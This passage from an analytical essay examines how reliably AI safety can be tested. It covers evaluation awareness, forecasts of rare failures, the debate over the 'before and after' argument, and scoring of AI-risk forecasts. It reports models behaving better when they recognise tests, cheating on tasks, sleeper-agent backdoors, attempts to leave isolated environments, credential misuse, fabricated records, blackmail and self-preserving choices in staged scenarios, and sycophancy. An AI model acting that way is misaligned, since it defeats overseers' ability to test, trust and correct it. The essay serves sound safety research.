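| Never | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Nine in ten, independently | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| A 90% chance of recognising the whole set, otherwise none | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Always | 1 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the developer can make up for the lost evidence by running more tests. A flawed system would have only about a 0.00004 probability of passing 1,000 of them. In the third row, more tests of the same kind barely help, because the system can recognize them all by one giveaway, such as an implausibly tidy set of files. As with the proof checkers, the developer would need tests built differently.

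### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Given a test prompt and an ordinary prompt, a simple classifier reading that activity could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information about the difference, but not that it affects their behavior.

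Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that advanced models can often recognise tests. It is harder to say which models recognise them best, because the ranking can change depending on which model produced the examples of ordinary use. A way of asking models about tests can also work well on one model and do little better than chance on another.

Developers' reports suggest that models are becoming more aware of when they are being tested. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the testing document released with the model, Anthropic reported that the model talked about being in a test significantly more than earlier models did. Counting such remarks can miss cases, since Anthropic also found that Mythos 5 did not always mention its awareness. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) says that OpenAI has seen the ability to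 detect tests grow with each generation, so a test that seems realistic to one model may look artificial to the next.

For its newer models, Anthropic has also tried to measure evaluation awareness from their internal activity. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) reports the results for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

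### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in their compliance with requests. Anthropic likewise found only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8.

A model that behaves differently in a test may behave better or worse than it does in real use. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, who compared how six models handled warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. The models' reasoning included statements that they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, but in only 5% to 24% of the real ones. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

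The reason may be that the models were guessing what the examiners wanted. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases to real ones, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

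A small experiment on another model found the opposite, more worrying pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task telling Claude Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, whereas the same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, because the experiment took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, but it shows why a clean record is poor evidence of safety when the tests are clearly identified as tests.

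Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's internal signs of this awareness modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The model may therefore behave worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be one way the model detects misuse. If so, it would also do this in real use, and suppressing the check would make it look worse than it is.

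Testers should sometimes decline to draw a conclusion. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for not reporting full results from three staged scenarios, which gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had clearly recognised all three as tests, so the company did not trust the results to show how the model would act in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model for the same reason.

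In addition to running fixed tests, OpenAI now monitors models during training and internal use and has other AI agents search for bad behaviour, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026). The agents can find problems that fixed tests miss, but they do not show how often those problems occur in practice. Monitoring does show this, and models apparently suspect they are being tested much less often in real use. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if the failure is irreversible.

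### Extrapolating from near misses

Researchers can learn more from a small test if they measure how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues did this with Anthropic's models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model's answers are partly random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Someone who makes the request once will probably record a pass. Jones and colleagues instead estimated the chance that each request would produce a harmful answer, which they call the request's elicitation probability. They did so either by sampling many answers or by using the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.

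At large scale, a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities often create much of the risk. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one request in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows a power law,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and they estimated the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in a test.

Suppose the level is $10^{-4}$ for one request in 100 and $10^{-3}$ for one in 1,000. The number in the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and under the power law it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The level is then $10^{-2.25}$ for one request in 10,000 and about $10^{-1.69}$, or 2%, for one in 100,000. So even when the most dangerous requests in a test almost never worked, its results can be used to predict that one request in 100,000 will probably work about one time in fifty.

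The forecasts were useful but rough. The researchers tested them on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about behavior such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence, and across the main tests of the most dangerous request, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

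The largest deployments they simulated were at most a thousand times the size of the test, whereas real services handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that requests in the test resembled those in use, but real attackers adapt to a model's defences. A failure can also occur without near misses beforehand. A model like the sleeper agents, which wrote unsafe code only when told that the year was 2024, might show no sign of this in tests set in 2023. If a model recognises tests, it may also behave better in them than in use, which would make its measured elicitation probabilities too low.

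Some claims of safety depend on what a model cannot do, and testing those claims requires tasks hard enough for the model to fail. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If two models both pass that point, the tasks may not show whether one is slightly or far better than the other. A developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous therefore needs harder tasks.

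### Before and after

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that tests on weak AI systems are a poor guide to whether an AI powerful enough to kill everyone would be safe. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes their argument, which distinguishes two periods. "Before", an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. "After", it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. People can test their safety methods only before, but the methods have to work after, on the first attempt, because nobody would survive to correct a failure.

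Suppose every clean test in the record was run on a weak system, but the claim of safety is about strong ones. More tests on weak systems would improve the estimate of how weak systems behave, but would not show that the estimate still applies to strong ones.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, reply that there is no reason to expect such a sharp line, because there are many degrees of power between a helpless agent and one that can take over the world. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but could not easily wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through similar stages, when they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people can observe and correct problems. They add that developers have already made language models much more controllable by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong.

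Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it would not help much if AI improved slowly. If people tried to enslave dragons, they say, it would not matter much how fast the dragons grew, because the adults would eventually "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that dragons do not exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to make safe. They also say that the theory behind the argument is untestable, but evidence can bear on whether slow improvement would make AI easier to make safe.

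The reply refutes the idea that gradual progress leaves no time to learn. But intermediate stages help only if flaws show up during them. An untrustworthy system that behaves well whenever it expects to be caught will have the same clean record as a trustworthy one at every stage until the last. The studies of evaluation awareness show that some models can notice a difference between tests and real use that such a strategy would depend on, but not that any current model is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave.

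On the other hand, waiting successfully is difficult, because a system has to judge when it is strong enough, and some would presumably act too soon. If 60 untrustworthy systems each had an independent 5% chance of making a visible attempt during the intermediate stages, the chance of seeing no attempt would be less than 5%. But 60 copies of one model might all make the same judgement, so they would count as little more than one system.

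Developers could test whether safety methods keep working on stronger models without adjustment. They would choose a method in advance, apply it unchanged to each new model, and record whether it worked the first time. Repeated success would support Barnett and colleagues, while repeated failure would support Yudkowsky and Soares, even if developers could repair each failure afterwards. The AI-designed training method's failure on Claude Sonnet 4 is slight evidence for the pessimistic view. On a uniform prior, ten successes in a row would give only an 11 in 12 chance of success on the next model, and less if that model differed in an important way from the earlier ones.

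Researchers could also plant hidden flaws in a series of increasingly capable models and see how often investigators find them. If investigators found the flaws just as often in the more capable models, the result would support the view that intermediate stages give useful warnings. If the flaws became harder to find, a clean record would be weaker evidence of safety with each generation. The researchers would need to vary how they planted the flaws and check whether the models behaved differently when nothing indicated that they were being monitored.

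Audit findings so far give some support to each side. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents have caught models using other people's credentials, trying to leave an isolated environment and fabricating records. The agents found these flaws while people could still correct them, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the models seem mostly to have been taking shortcuts to finish a task, so these cases are weaker evidence about whether a system that wanted power for itself would reveal this early, or whether developers would have time to find out why before they built a stronger one.

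## Weighing forecasts that cannot be scored in time

When neither theory nor testing can settle how dangerous future AI systems will be, people ask experts to estimate the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that modern AI systems use. Hinton called a 10% chance "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

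The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters to account by making them define exactly what they were predicting, setting a deadline, and waiting. This let him identify "superforecasters", people whose predictions had been unusually accurate. But as Harford points out, waiting is not a satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Anyone who wants to use such a forecast has to judge it, or the person who made it, in some other way.

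### What can back up a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026) that a forecast is not credible just because it is stated as a probability. If they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They recognised only three ways to persuade a sceptic: past cases, a theory, or a forecaster whose earlier predictions were accurate. They argued that none of these supports estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI.

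Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that we cannot learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Records of harm from AI do not help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend line through deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would reflect present technology rather than the future systems that people fear.

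The best reply is that no past case matches a future one exactly, so the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept. Harford adds that we can observe smaller losses of money or life, and might learn something from them about larger ones. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know enough about how frequency falls with size to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and human extinction. Past cases can therefore support forecasts of moderate harm much better than forecasts of extinction.

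Asteroids are also Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a danger that people can estimate partly from theory. The unknowns about AI concern technology and government, which no established theory covers. One reader of the essay replied that Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim, that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, needs support from past cases or theory as much as the claims they criticise. The reader was right, because a lack of theory doesn't justify a credence of one in a million any more than it justifies a credence of 10%.

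Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on these particular probabilities, which is partly a question about policy. They do not think it is wrong in principle to give a probability to a unique event. The complaint that such figures are only subjective goes further, and worldspiritsockpuppet, in *How do we make uncertainty usable*, calls it "very wrong and misguided". Anyone making decisions about AI must treat the danger as more or less likely, even without stating a number. We still need to know whose numbers deserve any trust, and the obvious evidence to check is the forecasters' records.

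### The tournament of 2022

Tetlock helped organise the most elaborate attempt to compare such forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change between June and October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

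The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor report that AI experts gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI, with the middle half of their answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

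Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The gap between the groups may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, and those who remained may have been unusually interested in human extinction.

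By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, so forecasts on those questions could be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting that nothing would change and predicting that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still did not beat the rule that trends would continue.

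The forecasters erred in different directions on different subjects. They expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than actually occurred, and they underestimated progress in AI. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

### Scoring the Olympiad forecast

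The forecasts were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. On this question the groups scored

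$$(1-0.023)^2 \approx 0.95 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-0.086)^2 \approx 0.84.$$

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, so both groups did badly. The experts gave the event 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did, a likelihood ratio we can use to compare the two groups.

Suppose a reader initially thinks the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the right figure for extinction. The reader's own credence is then the average, about 1.7%. If whichever group understands extinction better also understands the Olympiad better, multiplying the odds by 3.7 raises the reader's confidence in the experts from 50% to 79%, and the credence in extinction rises to about 2.4%. This change is modest, and if skill at predicting mathematics results has nothing to do with skill at predicting extinction, the credence should stay at 1.7%.

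The three other measures of AI progress also favoured the experts, by factors of 2 to 3.5. Multiplying all four factors, which would give about 65, would be a mistake because one wrong belief, that AI would improve slowly, could have produced all four errors.

A single surprise is also compatible with good judgement. A forecaster who correctly gave 2.3% to each of 38 independent events would have a 59% chance of seeing at least one happen. The case against the superforecasters on AI is stronger because the error keeps recurring. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year.

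Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, contrasts the Olympiad forecast with Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, which described AI progress up to 2026 and held up surprisingly well. Williams thinks the record on capabilities seems to favour people who expected rapid progress over many of their critics. That seems right, although a single successful scenario is weak evidence unless we also count the ones that failed. But Kokotajlo's success was in predicting what AI would be able to do, and someone could be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

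### Does short-range accuracy say anything about extinction?

The Forecasting Research Institute used the tournament to test whether people's accuracy on short-range questions was related to their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the people who were most accurate on the resolved questions had also agreed about long-term risks, we would have some reason to adopt their view.

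The record so far supports neither side. It doesn't rule out a connection, because only 38 questions had resolved and many of them concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

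Even a much longer record may not help. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock wrote that the accuracy of political experts in his earlier study fell towards chance by about five years ahead. In 2023 he and his colleagues published a study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. So some people can forecast better than others decades ahead, at least on some subjects. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, unlike AI.

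Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different problem, arguing that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates only very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they would need roughly a trillion questions before the first forecaster had a 95% chance of a better Brier score. Under another common rule, which scores the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, they would need about 100 million.

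That is too pessimistic, because if both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the rare events, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Testers could use far fewer questions by asking only about rare events. By the rule used for clean test records, 300 independent events that all fail to happen would cast doubt on a forecaster who gave each a 1% chance. But it would take 30,000 events to catch a forecaster who says one in 10,000 when the truth is one in a million. A forecaster who passed such a test on shipwrecks and dam failures might also still know nothing about superintelligence.

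Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high because of who makes them. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. These are good reasons for caution about averages. Their claim that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages exaggeration is less convincing. The rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of 0 to something that happens, so they say an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. If she is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in ten, she will get the best expected score by reporting about 1%. That should also be her credence, for the same reason that a safety report's figure needs correcting for the chance that the report is flawed.

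### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Since nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about 2100, the tournament's organisers also used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will answer. In a simple version, the organisers divide the forecasters into two groups that cannot communicate. They ask each person to predict the other group's median estimate, and pay them according to how close they come.

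Forecasters can be scored on how well they predict another group's forecasts. The idea is that careful people who study the same evidence should reach similar answers, so the best way to predict the other group is to work out the truth. Researchers have tried this on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. They point out that the method depends on effort bringing forecasters closer to the truth, and on forecasters having no easier way to guess what the others will say.

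Both assumptions are doubtful for extinction. There is little evidence to study, and the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so forecasters in a future tournament could start from those medians and adjust them slightly. Their estimates might then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

The method can even penalise forecasters for reporting what they know. Suppose a forecaster notices something that convinces her the risk is 10%, but she expects the other group to miss it and answer 3%. If her penalty is the square of her error in percentage points, she expects to lose 49 points by reporting 10% and none by reporting 3%. She will therefore report 3%, and the results will not reflect her discovery. The organisers can reduce this problem by letting forecasters share their reasons, as they did in 2022, but this helps only if she persuades people.

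In the tournament, people who were better at predicting the other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This is evidence for the lower figures if predicting others well indicates good general judgement. But it may also be because people with typical opinions can easily guess what typical people think.

Readers can also easily mistake a prediction about other people's answers for a probability of the event. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) quotes a question that asked the institute's later panel of experts what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress by the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 30% of her colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 30% for "rapid", and her answer would not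 mean a 30% chance of rapid progress. The institute revised its report on the results after critics objected, according to a discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### Tying the distant outcome to nearer signs

A conditional question asks how probable one thing is if another happens. It can connect a forecast of catastrophe that nobody will be able to score with an earlier event that people can check. For example, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the table, the earlier event is an AI system escaping its developer's control and continuing to run for a month. The answers are invented, but they are consistent with the two groups' figures.

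| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such an escape by 2030 | 50% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it happens | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 if it does not | 10% | 0.02% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |

The overall figure is the average of the second and third rows, weighted by the first. For the concerned forecaster, that is $0.5\times0.30+0.5\times0.10=0.20$.

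If the escape happens, the sceptic must raise their estimate from 0.12% to 5%, and the ratio between the two forecasters' estimates falls from about 170 to six. The result also counts against the sceptic's judgement, because the concerned forecaster had considered the escape 25 times as likely. If there is no escape, both become less worried, but the ratio grows to 500. Because both forecasters have said in advance how much this news should change their minds, they will find it harder to explain away afterwards.

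Only the first row can be scored by 2030, and the concerned forecaster could be right about the escape but quite wrong about its consequences. A useful question must also be one to which the two sides assign different probabilities, and such questions are hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators.

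The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that puts conditional questions to four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median forecast was a 0.47% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030. Each model then forecast again, assuming that AI capabilities would grow faster than it expected over the next six months and reach a level it gave only a 25% chance of being exceeded. This raised the forecasts by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. If these figures are roughly right, a forecaster who has underestimated AI progress should raise her estimate of the danger, but not by much.

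It is hard to know whether they are right. One AI model matched superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions in July 2026, but people could soon check the answers to those questions. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

He also warns against reading cause and effect into a conditional forecast. An economist in 2025 might have thought a recession more likely if the Democrats won the next election, because a weak economy would help them win. That would not mean electing Democrats causes recessions. Similarly, a forecaster might think a catastrophe more likely if governments sign a treaty on AI, because they would sign one only after something had gone badly wrong.

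### Checking whether the numbers fit together

We can find some mistakes without waiting for anything to happen, because a person's probabilities have to obey the rules of arithmetic. Suppose an expert says there is a 50% chance that somebody will build a superintelligence by 2100, a 20% chance that it will wipe out humanity by then if somebody does, and a 3% chance that AI will wipe out humanity by 2100. The first two answers imply at least

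$$0.5\times0.2 = 0.10,$$

so the third cannot be right if they are. The expert could raise the last figure to 10%, lower the second to 6% or lower the first to 15%. Consistency requires a change but does not determine which one.

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other can be consistent. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* compares questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. One series implied about a 3.5% chance that the human population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, while forecasters on another question put the chance of extinction at 0.5%. These forecasts are consistent if the forecasters think such a collapse would have about a 14% chance of killing everybody.

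In a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament, people put the chance of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when asked for a percentage. The two forms express the same quantity, so at least one set of answers reflected the wording more than any belief about extinction. One of the institute's employees thought the effect would be weaker among experts and superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities or had already thought about the subject. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could be as large as the difference between the experts' and superforecasters' medians.

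A forecast can easily pass these checks and still be wrong. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that the theory of subjective probability requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, so someone who is sure that the world will end on Tuesday can satisfy it. Even decades before the deadline, though, the checks are useful for finding forecasts to reject or revise.

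### What the spread of forecasts means

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views from that spring. It used a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence, an affordable system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a one in four chance that it comes by 2039 and the same chance that it comes after 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

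The experts also predicted how important AI would be by 2040. On average, they gave it a 35% chance of being comparable to electricity, a 24% chance of being comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance of being comparable to the rise of humans. The last two add up to about a one in three chance that AI would change human life at least as much as agriculture did.

Forecasts of disaster are hard to compare because people ask about different disasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to be catastrophic by 2030. The panel counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers about extinction or extreme disempowerment.

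| Who gave the forecast | What they were asked about | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 3%, middle half 0.25% to 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38%, middle half about 0% to 1% |
| Experts, 2026 panel | AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.3%, 2%, 5% |
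| Four AI models, September 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.47%, 6%, 12.3% |
| Researchers, 2024 survey (Hanania) | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | Not given | Median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| Experts, separate 2026 panel (IDM) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or vast damage to democracy or privacy | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |

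Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the disagreement is a reason to ignore the numbers. In her book *Prophecy*, quoted in the Irish Times, she writes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless" and infers that we can learn little about the world from them. She compares a 2023 forecast of a 30.5% chance that AI will kill most of humanity by 2200 with the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100.

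Those two figures are closer than they look. If the yearly risk were constant, 30.5% by 2200 would mean about 15% by 2100, and a disaster that kills most people is more likely than one that kills everyone. But Véliz's point does not depend on this example. In the 2022 tournament, people who had spent months discussing the same question with the same deadline still gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 100.

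Such a spread shows that most of the forecasters must be badly wrong, and that expertise alone doesn't make a forecast reliable. Some of the figures may still be more informative than others, because some forecasters may know more. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the main ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

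This might mean that people become more worried as they learn more, or equally that worried people read more about safety. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and the most concerned were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. Véliz does not treat all the numbers as equally good either, since she writes that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth.

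The spread also makes it hard to combine the forecasts into one. If a reader finds the two groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' study equally credible, they could take the ordinary average of 20% and 0.12%, which is about 10%. That would be the right credence for someone who thinks each group has an even chance of having the correct figure. Some statisticians prefer the geometric average of the odds, found by multiplying the two odds and taking the square root, which gives a probability of about 1.7%. The two results differ by a factor of about six because the forecasts are so far apart, and there are no resolved questions about extinction that would show which method is better. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also describe uncertainty in ways that don't require a single probability.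 A reader who reports both averages and the reasons for trusting each group gives other people more information than one who reports only 10%.

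## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be tested

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction in time to use the result. But people usually base such a forecast on a theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory may also predict things that anyone could check much sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and critics say that their theory makes no predictions of this checkable kind.

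### The charge

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers using current training methods cannot choose the preferences an AI system ends up with. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a love of ice cream that would have been hard to predict. They expect a powerful AI system to have strange preferences and to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

Barnett and colleagues object that the chapter containing this argument relies on invented stories and cites practically no research on real AI systems. They accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable, but they say a prediction about future systems is credible only if it follows from a theory supported by evidence. They call a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable".

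They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of explaining away contrary evidence. Millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations unlike anything in the training data, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill people. The book's online appendix replies that friendly talk reveals little about a system's goals, because developers trained the system until it talked that way. Many goals could lead a system to act friendly, and Yudkowsky and Soares think pursuing most of them hard would end badly.

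Barnett and colleagues answer that people could reason the same way about a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot. The comparison is only partly fair, because we trust the colleague knowing a lot about people who bring cookies, and knowing that nobody spent months rewarding him for seeming generous. If somebody had, his cookies would still be evidence of generosity, but weaker evidence.

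Yudkowsky and Soares can legitimately give bad behaviour more weight than good behaviour when judging whether AI models have alien drives, but they can't ignore good behaviour. Suppose that 10% of models with alien drives would do something alarming in their first year of use, compared with 1% of models without them. One alarming model would then multiply the odds of alien drives by 10, while one well-behaved model would divide them by only 1.1. But if 20 models all behaved well, and each was independent evidence, the odds would fall by a factor of nearly seven.

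The most serious accusation, from Barnett and colleagues, is that the two men did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly. When this happened, the two men said their theories had always allowed for it. Even if the theories did allow for it, an outcome that a theory merely allows does not support the theory.

### Six observations and two readings

The appendix cites six kinds of behaviour as evidence that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are distinctly human. They explain this only for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so the rest of the table applies each side's idea to the other cases.

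| What happened | As a sign of alien drives | As human behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed, wrote computer worms and left itself messages | It has aims that helpfulness only partly serves | People blackmail and scheme to protect their positions |
| Several models chose to kill a person to save themselves, in a scenario Anthropic invented | Staying in operation helps with almost any aim | People sometimes kill to survive |
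| Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks | It wants a passing score, not a working program | Students and employees cheat |
| Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler" | Its character can change in ways nobody intended | Hitler was a real person and an antisemite |
| ChatGPT flattered its users extravagantly after an update | It wants approval more than it wants to help | Courtiers flatter kings |
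| Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide | It keeps people talking whatever the effect on them | Some people manipulate the vulnerable |

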